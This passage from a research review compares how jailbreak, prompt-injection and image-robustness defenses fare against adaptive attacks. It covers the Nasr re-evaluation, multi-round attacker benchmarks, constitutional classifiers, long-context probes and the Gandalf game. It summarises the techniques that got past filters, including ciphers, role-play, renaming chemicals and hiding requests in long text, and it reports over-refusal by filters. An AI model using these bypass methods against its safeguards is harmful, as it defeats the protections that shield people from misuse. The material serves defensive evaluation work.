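Some of the defenses also made the network less robust. The table shows four defenses that add a component to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and their accuracy under L-infinity changes of up to 8. The last column gives the accuracy of adversarial training alone.

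| Added component | Original test | Re-evaluation | Without the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% | about 50% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50% | 0.2% | over 40% |
| ME-Net | 50% | 32% | over 40% |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 44% | 42.5% |

Mixup Inference made almost no difference, and the other three components made the network less robust. This is probably because adversarial training teaches a network to resist only the changes found by the attack algorithm used in training. If a component prevents that algorithm from finding damaging changes, the network doesn't train on them.

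When added to adversarial training, thermometer encoding, which changes how the network receives color values, seemed to raise accuracy by 30 points under the original attack but lowered it by 20 under the better one. Comparison with an undefended baseline would not have revealed this harm without a strong attack.

### Twelve defenses for language models

Language model researchers repeated many of these mistakes, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; published at USENIX Security 2026). Designers typically tested their defenses on fixed collections of old attack prompts, or with general-purpose attack algorithms that took no account of the defense. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-evaluated 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

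Most of the 12 defenses were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The researchers tuned an automated attack to each defense, choosing the one they thought most likely to work.

| Approach | Defense | Attack success on re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
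| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI | above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | above 90% |
| | Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Test that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | above 80% |
| | MELON | 95% |

Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark had succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

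Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's original test procedure, so they warn that the figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses. For StruQ, an attack succeeded if the model printed a chosen phrase, while for Circuit Breakers it had to produce harmful content. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on a task that the attacker substituted for the user's. PIGuard's 71% is therefore weak evidence that it is safer than the defenses in other rows, and 71% is still a high rate for a filter meant to stop attacks.

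Attacks on MELON give the most direct evidence of how much knowing a defense helps an attacker. MELON runs the model a second time with a different request that the attacker isn't supposed to know. A persistent search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this check, and knowing exactly how it worked raised that to 95%.

The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every scenario tested. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants in 100%. The participants' figure counts a scenario if any of them solved it, so it doesn't measure one person's chance of success. The participants had only limited information about the systems they attacked, so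 attackers don't need full access to beat these defenses.

These results make the false alarms from StruQ and Protect AI's filter, described earlier, harder to justify, because ordinary users face them even when informed attackers get through. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful as one layer of protection, because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks.

### What more attempts reveal

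A test can also understate the danger by stopping too early. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. The defending model has a job, such as handling support tickets, and a rule it must not break, such as keeping a code secret. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and can see how the defender responded to its earlier attempts, but the defender starts each round with no memory of them.

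The team ran 945 contests, using three models as both attackers and defenders. The table shows the share of contests the attacker won against each defending model.

| Defending model | First round only | Up to 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising at round 15, so an attacker who continued for more rounds might succeed more often than the last column shows. Jain and colleagues give a slightly higher range for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%, in their abstract for the ICML 2026 conference.

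Extra attempts help mainly because the attacker learns from them. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those that couldn't won none of 36, although they also had 15 attempts. Letting the defending model remember earlier rounds reduced the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%.

The researchers then replayed successful attacks. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two models. A designer who tests a new system on attacks collected from an older one may therefore find that most of them fail, even if the new system is just as vulnerable to attacks designed for it.

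The benchmark tests models without any published defense, so it measures how the test procedure affects results, not how often defenses fail. But Jain and colleagues tried one simple precaution, a paragraph telling the model to trust its original task over later additions that contradict it. In an adaptive test on six scenarios, this lowered the attacker's success rate from 41% to 26%. It stopped every attack in two scenarios that involved false claims of authority, but made no difference in one where the model had to protect a password.

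Most combinations of scenario, attacker and defender had only five contests, so small differences between the three models mean little, but larger follow-up tests confirmed some differences within scenarios. Opus gave away the password in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in three, while Gemini accepted a false claim of authority in 26 of 60 and Opus in none.

### How much an attacker can spend

Critics object that few real attackers resemble the ones in these tests. Apruzzese and colleagues titled a paper "Real attackers don't compute gradients," meaning that real attackers don't calculate the slope of the loss the way standard image attacks do. They could not identify a real attacker who had done so, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*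 (2026) adds that outsiders usually can't see inside a network intrusion detector or send it test queries. It concludes that most defenses against gradient-based attacks have major drawbacks and little benefit in network intrusion detection.

A related objection is that a defense can be worth having even if every attack eventually succeeds. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) accepts that adaptive attacks expose inflated claims, but argues that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic opponents. Locks and safes work the same way. *TRACE* (2026) turns this idea into a formula:

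cost per success = average effort per request / share of requests that succeed

The value of a defense is then the attacker's effort per success with the defense divided by the effort per success without it. Suppose an attacker of an undefended model spends an average of 10 queries on each forbidden request and succeeds with half of them, or 20 queries per success. With a defense, the attacker spends an average of 180 queries and succeeds with 90%, or 200 queries per success. The ratio is 10, so the defense has made each success take ten times as many queries. A ratio below 1 would mean the defense had backfired. The rise in attack success rate from 50% to 90% looks like a backfire, but it happened only because the attacker tried much harder.

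*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks the same number of queries, noting that real attackers pay for each query and risk detection if they send too many suspicious ones.

Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on an attack's computation, such as capping it below several thousand steps. They argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defense works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a defense can rely, as encryption does, on requiring more computation than current technology can deliver, but a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break within 24 hours doesn't meet that standard.

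Attackers may not need gradients either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that attackers could run a similar search by trial and error. The competition supports this for language models, since people found successful attacks by hand.

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that layers of imperfect defenses have clearly helped protect users. They see progress against average attacks but little in the worst case. Rare successful attacks matter more as models become able to do more harm. A spam filter that stops 99% of spam is useful, but a single successful request for help with a biological weapon could be a disaster.

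The cost of an attack also depends on whether the attacker can reuse it. A jailbreak that costs $1,000 to find costs $1 per use if it works on 1,000 requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works on a set share of the requests in a subject area, such as chemistry or explosives.

Measuring the cost of breaking a defense is reasonable when the defense only has to deter most attackers, but it still requires adaptive attacks. A poorly chosen attack will lead testers to overestimate the cost, just as the original tests of the image defenses overestimated accuracy. To support a claim that a defense costs $10,000 to break, its designers have to look for someone who can break it for $100.

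## Evidence from defenses in use

A defense in use receives inputs that no test designer chose. Its record can show how often it interrupts real users, what it costs to run and whether its errors change over time. The record is much worse at showing missed attacks, because they look like ordinary requests in the logs. A month without alarms may mean that nobody attacked or that the filter missed every attack. Companies also choose which figures to publish. The best published evidence therefore combines false alarms found in real traffic with misses found by invited attackers.

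### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a language model receives a million prompts a day and 100 of them are attacks. A filter detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, so it catches 99 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms. The share of its flags that are right is

99 / (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%,

or about one in a hundred. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, one day's flags take about 840 hours to check, which would occupy 105 people working eight-hour shifts.

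Better detection hardly helps, because even a perfect detection rate would catch only one more attack a day. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Adding a second filter can achieve this if the two filters make independent mistakes. If the second filter has the same error rates as the first and the system blocks only prompts that both flag, it blocks 98 attacks and about 100 harmless prompts a day. If both filters react to the same suspicious words, the second one removes far fewer false alarms.

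This problem appeared in network security long before it appeared in language models. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why operators seldom used machine-learning anomaly detectors to find intruders, despite years of research. One reason was that every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, so even a very low false-alarm rate can make a detector unusable, whereas a shop loses little by recommending the wrong book. Normal network traffic also varies so much that unusual activity is common and mostly harmless. An alert shows only that activity is unusual, so the operator still has to work out whether it is an attack.

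Sommer and Paxson also argued that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to its training examples than at finding new kinds of attack, which is what researchers wanted anomaly detectors to do. They recommended giving each detector a narrow task and studying its mistakes closely. Designers of jailbreak filters have an advantage because they can train on examples of attacks. But when attacks are rare, their filters, like anomaly detectors, can raise mostly false alarms even with a low false-positive rate.

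### Filters trained on written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the strongest published case that designers can widen a filter beyond the attacks they already know. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company generates training examples from written rules:

1. The designers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
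2. A language model that has not learned to refuse harmful requests writes prompts for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Language models translate and reword these examples, put them into the style of known jailbreaks, and invent further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. The team trains one classifier on prompts and another on answers. The second updates its score with each new token (a word or part of a word), so it can stop an answer midway.

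The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones, because they train the classifiers to accept most questions about chemistry. When a new threat appears, the designers can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks. The designers still assume that they have listed the dangerous subjects and that the classifiers will detect them in disguised requests, but they no longer need to foresee the wording of each attack.

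The team first tested a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports succeeded, even though an answer counted if it had only half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for it to be deployed.

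One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team traced it to a software error. The system had been releasing up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, which testing the classifier alone would not have revealed.

An improved version that covered only chemical weapons was far more usable. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test, it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The team had kept the test's jailbreak techniques and text changes out of the training examples, so the result is good evidence that the filter generalizes to new forms of attack. It is weaker evidence about new subjects, because every attempt was aimed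 at getting an answer to one of ten questions about chemical weapons. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of weapons, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of real traffic.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model. Its web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats over a week. Four of them passed all eight levels, all in the last two days, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

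The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. Even so, the result shows that "no universal jailbreak found" depends on who is looking and for how long.

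### What the second version changed

Anthropic's later tests exposed two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through a long, harmless-looking text, or have the model answer in coded language that looked innocent when read without the prompt. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) introduced a classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together.

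That classifier used a lot of compute, so its developers put lighter checks in front of it. In the final system, a probe scores every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores. This works well partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, as needed in the base-rate example.

The table compares four versions. A "serious weakness" is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

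| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The drop in cost is the clearest gain. For refusals, the paper's headline comparison is between the final system's 0.05% and the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but its own table lists the earlier system at 0.073%. On that like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and the two intermediate versions had even lower refusal rates than the final system.

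The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long *shadow deployment*, in which a filter scores real conversations without blocking them, so developers can measure interruptions before users experience any. At that rate, a service with a million prompts a day would refuse 500. If 100 of the million were attacks and the filter caught them all, four in five refused prompts would still be harmless, far fewer than the 99 in 100 in the earlier example.

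The evidence on robustness is weaker than it appears in the table. Attackers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Combining the three newer versions gives stronger evidence, with eight weaknesses in about 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system. But the protected model, the questions and the rewards also differed between some of the tests.

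No participant in the reward program found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but expert attackers outside the program did, using automated tools and substantial effort. This fits the finding of Nasr and colleagues that determined attackers usually bypass defenses.

A filter can still limit the damage by forcing attackers to use awkward formats. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two evasion methods affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions. It fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get worse help, a benefit that a simple success rate doesn't measure. The difference between the two methods also suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

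### From short prompts to very long ones

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a different realistic shift, from short inputs to long ones. The Google DeepMind team trained probes for its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It trained nearly all of them only on short inputs, but Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once. To create long test inputs, the team placed harmful or harmless requests in large collections of computer code.

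| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (weighted average) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, switched to highest score in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

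Averaging scores across all tokens explains the misses. Suppose a probe scores each suspicious token +2 and each ordinary token −1. An attack of 200 suspicious tokens averages +2 on its own, but inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses the attack.

Using the highest single score avoids this dilution but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to trigger a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million scores high by accident, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, while a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. The fourth probe in the table averages scores over ten neighboring tokens at a time and takes the highest average, so one stray token can't easily trigger it and the rest of the prompt can't dilute an attack's score.

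Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the better design was a much cheaper way to handle length. The same probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

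Because attacks are rare, they chose a threshold by giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. They gave false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions less weight than misses because they considered occasional mistakes there acceptable. A company with many security professionals among its customers might choose different weights.

These findings informed probes that Google DeepMind has since deployed in Gemini. The designers knew the error rates before relying on the probes. Those rates come from test sets, some based on real user traffic, so they don't measure how many real attackers the probes have stopped.

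### Harm that a refusal count misses

Gandalf is an online game in which players try to trick a language model into revealing a password. The security company Lakera made the game and has run it since 2023. A player must enter the password to reach the next level, so the game records whether each attack worked without anyone having to judge it.

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) compared defenses using a randomized version of the Gandalf game. Over about five weeks, 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts. Because the players were trying to attack the system, the researchers also sent harmless prompts through the same defenses to see how they affected ordinary users.

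Their measure, D-SEC (Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model), scores the two groups separately:

V = (1 − λ) × Q + λ × R

A defense's score is (1 − λ)Q + λR, where Q is the share of attackers who never succeed, R is the share of ordinary sessions in which the defense blocks nothing, and λ is the weight the developer chooses to give ordinary users. Suppose defense A stops 90% of attackers and blocks nothing in 95% of ordinary sessions, while defense B stops 97% of attackers and blocks nothing in 80% of ordinary sessions. With λ = 0.5, A scores higher, at 0.925 to B's 0.885. With λ = 0.1, B scores higher, at 0.953 to A's 0.905.

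Small error rates also add up when counted over whole sessions. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of prompts, and its errors are independent, it interrupts about 10% of ten-prompt conversations.

But some defenses made the service worse without blocking anyone. Several levels of the game used extra instructions that told the model to protect the password. Longer instructions made the model's answers to harmless prompts significantly shorter and changed their content. Shorter instructions had a smaller effect. A developer who counted only refusals would record all these sessions as successes. Shorter answers aren't always worse, so this is indirect evidence that quality fell. A developer could check by asking people to compare answers with and without the defense.

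Combining defenses made the game much harder. Only 2.9% to 6.4% of the players who attempted the level with all the defenses passed it, depending on the task. When the researchers sent recorded attacks to three of the defenses separately, all three blocked the same attack only 14.5% of the time, so each defense caught attacks that another missed. Ending a session after three flags stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past the combined defense. However, this made the system somewhat worse for users with unusual but legitimate requests, and a real attacker might get around it by opening another account.

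Players competing for a password may behave differently from criminals. The researchers also took their harmless prompts from other sources, including 60 that they wrote to provoke false alarms, and the measured harm to users depended heavily on the choice of these prompts. A company can solve this by sampling its own traffic, just as Allegro could study real label errors because its staff had records of misfiled products.

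### Filters and model releases in 2026

Companies now use filters as one of the safeguards for their strongest models, sometimes as a precaution. Anthropic, for example, activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 before determining whether the model needed them. Deciding when to use such protections became much harder in 2026, as the company's experience with Claude Fable 5 shows.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, and the US government restricted it within days, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The model returned with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocked more than 99% of attempts to use the jailbreak technique that had prompted the restrictions. That figure is for a known attack, so it doesn't indicate how well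 the classifier would block a new one.

These safeguards soon hindered users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company blocked about 85% fewer biology requests to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Such a large cut suggests that the original setting was far too strict for ordinary biologists, although the figure doesn't show how many dangerous requests the looser setting lets through.

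Fortune (2026) reported that a safeguard in Fable 5 silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. After researchers complained, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible. Because the safeguard did not refuse these requests, counting refusals would not have revealed the change in service, as with the instructions in Gandalf.

A filter can also fail because nobody turned it on. Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Testing the classifiers' accuracy could not have revealed this gap, and outsiders learned of it only because the company published it.

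On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. The stated reason for the pause covers safety and security measures in general, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's filters have become less accurate. But relying on a filter that misses a constant 5% of attacks becomes more dangerous as the model behind it becomes more capable.

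## How often defenses fail or backfire

When researchers have tested several published defenses in one study under new conditions, most have failed. Backfires are harder to count because many of these studies had no undefended baseline. Researchers rarely choose defenses at random, so the failure rate in one study isn't a reliable estimate for defenses in general.

### Counts across studies

In the table below, a defense failed if it gave no useful gain or lost much of the protection measured in its original conditions. It backfired if it did worse than its baseline, which is ordinary training for label correction and adversarial training, the general-purpose base model for guard models, and random scores for anomaly detectors. A dash means the study didn't report that baseline.

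*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that tried to extract secrets from nine defended set-ups, revising its attacks over hundreds of rounds. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites Zhan and colleagues' test of eight defenses against instructions hidden in outside material.

| Study | Tested | Failed | Backfired | Size of loss | How chosen |
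|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rączkowska and colleagues, product titles | 9 | 9 | 3 | 2.1–4.6 points below baseline | Established methods of several types |
| Ma and colleagues, clinical labels | 10 | 8–10 | 8–10 | 0.7–11.7 points below baseline | Representative general-purpose methods |
| Kang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 2 | 2 | 0 under new attacks, 2 on unaltered images | 20–22 points below baseline on unaltered images | Standard adversarial training |
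| OODRobustBench | 706 | Not counted | – | Average drop of 18–42 points on CIFAR-10 | Mostly adversarially trained models |
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 | 10 | None reported | Half added no robustness | Detectors from seven papers |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | 7 | – | Six broken completely | All that met a stated standard at one conference |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 | 3 of the 4 compared | About 8–40 points below baseline | To illustrate different ideas |
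| Fomin | 4 | 4 | – | AUC drop of 8.0–16.5 points | One probe design on four models |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 | 12 | – | Attacks succeed 71–100% of the time | To cover many techniques |
| Zhan and colleagues, in *Beyond Pattern Matching* | 8 | 8 | – | Attacks succeed over 50% of the time | Published defenses |
| *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* | 9 | All but output filtering | – | Secrets leaked | Different set-ups |
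| Liu and colleagues, finance policy | 5 | 4 | 4 | F1 0.03–0.16 below baseline | Guard models compared with their base models |
| Gutbrod and colleagues, surgical video | 24 | Not counted | 9 on near anomalies, 18 on far ones | KNN 0.12 below guessing on far anomalies | Detectors mostly developed on photographs |

The defenses whose performance drops most on an unfamiliar policy are not always the ones that end up worse than their base models. In Liu and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 1B did much worse on the finance policy than on the familiar one but still beat its base model. Granite Guardian's performance dropped very little, but it did worse than its base model.

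The number of methods that backfire can also vary within one study. Ma and colleagues tested ten methods on three datasets. When they used a validation set to choose the stopping point, all ten did worse than ordinary training on the healthcare workers' eye photographs, but only four did on the chest X-rays. At the end of training, six did worse on the eye photographs and eight on the X-rays. Across all three datasets, methods did worse in 22 of 30 comparisons under either stopping rule, so the total doesn't show the large difference between datasets.

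### Why the rates can't be averaged

Attackers tend to test defenses they expect to break. If an attack fails, they have little to publish, because a better attack might still succeed. The published failure rate of defenses can therefore be very high even if the true rate is modest.

Suppose 30 of 100 defenses would fail against a good attacker. Attackers can often recognize a weak design, so they test 15 of the 30 weak defenses but only five of the 70 sound ones. Of the 20 they test, 75% fail. They publish all 15 successful attacks but only one of the five unsuccessful ones, which raises the published failure rate to 15 out of 16, or 94%.

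In terms of odds, the calculation is

published odds of failure = true odds × selection ratio × publication ratio = (30/70) × 7 × 5 = 15.

In this invented example, the selection ratio is 7 because attackers test half of the weak defenses and one fourteenth of the sound ones. The publication ratio is 5 because a successful attack is five times as likely to be published as a failed one. The real ratios are unknown, so a published failure rate of 94% is compatible with a true rate of either 30% or 94%.

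Nasr and colleagues tested 12 well-known defenses that covered a wide range of techniques, and all 12 failed. This is strong evidence against those techniques as people currently use them, but it doesn't give a failure rate for all defenses, because the 12 weren't a random sample. If they had been, 12 failures would put the true failure rate above about 78% with 95% confidence.

Athalye and colleagues avoided much of this problem by taking one conference and testing every defense there that met a stated standard. Seven of the nine defenses (78%) failed. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 40% to 97%. The sample also covers only image defenses from one year.

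The defenses available to test are also a selected group, because designers publish the ones that did well in their own experiments. Some of that success comes from luck or a convenient dataset, so scores would tend to fall in a new test even if the errors had not changed.

Other kinds of selection hide failures. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) warns that published attacks may be a biased sample, because skilled attackers may never disclose their successes. A company's record of known break-ins can therefore make its defenses look better than they are. Attackers' papers can have the opposite effect for defenses in general.

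Benchmark designers add another bias by looking for conditions that existing methods handle badly, since a benchmark that every method passes is of little use. They also mean different things by "realistic." Rączkowska and colleagues use it for sellers' mistakes, Gutbrod and colleagues for new diseases and operations, and Nasr and colleagues for an attacker with plenty of time and computing power. Averaging the failure rates they report would give a number that applies to none of these situations.

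How well a defense works depends on the errors or attacks used to test it. In Islam and colleagues' tests with controlled corruptions, Co-teaching helped under some error patterns and did harm under others. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* notes that earlier comparisons of jailbreak defenses, including one that tested nine defenses against 19 attacks, consistently found that no defense was best everywhere.

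### Audits of published papers

Audits offer evidence from papers that were not chosen for having a breakable defense. For *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) looked through all the papers from ten years of the four leading security conferences and selected 30 that used machine learning prominently, on subjects such as malware, network intrusion and website fingerprinting. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten flaws and gave its authors the benefit of the doubt.

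Every paper had at least three of the flaws, fully or partly. A shorter version of the study, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), gives the share of papers in which each flaw was fully present. The table shows the seven most common flaws.

| Flaw | Fully present |
|---|---|
| Data that don't represent the real problem | 60% |
| Training with information unavailable in practice | 57% |
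| Testing only in a laboratory | 47% |
| Performance measures unsuited to the task | 33% |
| Shortcuts in the data | 20% |
| Missing or weak comparison methods | 20% |
| No proper account of attacks on the model itself | 17% |

Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers, counting partial cases. The papers discussed only 22% of their flaws. These percentages are not failure rates, because some flaws are hard to avoid and a flawed test doesn't prove that the defense is bad.

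To find out how much the flaws matter, Arp and colleagues reran experiments in four fields where they had published. In one, they trained two Android malware detectors on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. The detectors caught 96% and 88% of the malware, but only 85% and 73% when the malware also came from Google Play. A Google Play web address had been one of the five most useful signs of a harmless app, so the detectors had partly learned to recognize the store. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 and 2.5 points because ten in eleven apps were harmless, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden most of the drop in detection.

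The team also tested Kitsune, an anomaly detector for network traffic that uses an ensemble of neural networks and 115 features. In recorded traffic from a Mirai botnet attack, it caught 88% of malicious packets at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A simple rule that counted packets in each ten-second window caught 99.6%. The simulated attack was so obvious that the test couldn't justify Kitsune's complexity, though Kitsune might do better on other attacks.

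A detector of software vulnerabilities also did worse than a simpler method, catching 82% of vulnerable code samples when the simpler method caught 96% at the same false-alarm rate. In the remaining experiment, two systems that identify programmers from their code lost 48% of their accuracy when the team deleted unused code that contestants had copied from one task to the next. Retraining the systems without that code reduced the loss to 6% to 7%. None of the four experiments showed a system performing worse than no system.

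In a later audit, *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 72 language-model papers they found that met their criteria at eight leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. They checked for nine flaws and found at least one in every paper. The reviewers agreed only moderately (0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the exact share of papers with each flaw is less certain than the general pattern.

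The most common flaw, fully present in 74% of papers, was not identifying the exact model. In Evertz and colleagues' own tests, attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% of the time against another. Researchers who tested a defense on one version and the undefended baseline on the other could report that the defense lowered or raised the attack success rate by 11.5 percentage points, even if it had no effect.

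Data leakage, where test examples may have entered the training data, was present or likely in 65% of the papers. In a controlled experiment, adding a fifth of the test set to the training data raised F1 scores by 0.08 to 0.11. But when the team asked seven models to complete entries from a well-known collection of software vulnerabilities, none reproduced any of the 100 code-change descriptions or 100 functions. More than half of the affected papers had only "likely" leakage, and the completion test suggests that some of those suspicions are wrong.

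Faulty software adds to the uncertainty. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined 31 benchmarks for language-model safety and found that only 39% of their code repositories ran without modification. Research teams that repair the code differently can get different results for the same defense.

### The range for each kind of defense

The backfire rate for label-noise correction ranges from three in nine on product titles to ten in ten on clinical images. When correction backfired, scores usually fell by 1 to 12 points. But several robust loss functions raised scores by about 20 points on the CIFAR-10 photographs with the worst human labels, so neither rate applies to human errors in general.

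Adversarial training usually fails against new kinds of attack but rarely makes results worse there, whereas it often does on unaltered images. On images changed by something other than an attacker, its effect ranged from a loss of 30 points to a gain of 5.7, depending on the change. Informed attackers broke between seven in nine and all of the other image defenses in the table, but most of those defenses were not adversarial training, so their failures are not evidence against it.

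All four separate filters that Nasr and colleagues tested failed against informed attackers. One in five guard models did worse than their base models on the familiar policy, and four in five did worse on the finance policy. We don't know how many filters are worse than no filter, because no study in the table measured whether they do more harm by blocking harmless prompts than they prevent by stopping attacks.

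Failure rates vary most for anomaly detectors. On surgical video, between 38% and 75% of detectors did worse than guessing, depending on the anomalies. Detectors also did worse than guessing in about half of the class-split tests on CIFAR-10. But on the factory benchmark AeBAD, three detectors each lost less than 4 points and stayed well above guessing. The ranking of Krumpl and colleagues' 21 detectors changed with the classifier's training recipe, so a failure count from one classifier may not hold for another.

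### Defenses that held up

Two defenses against prompt injection did well by moving part of the protection outside the language model. One of them, tested in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Code can search for secrets that the developer knows in advance, but it can't search for instructions for making a weapon in the same way, because they have no fixed wording.

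*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defense that controls an AI agent's actions from outside the model. An adaptive attack succeeded less than 5% of the time, although the test was small (n = 3). The paper also cites a benchmark in which defenses of this type had trouble setting suitable rules and blocked legitimate actions in realistic tasks.

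The table lists these and other defenses that kept a useful share of their protection.

| Defense | What it withstood | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
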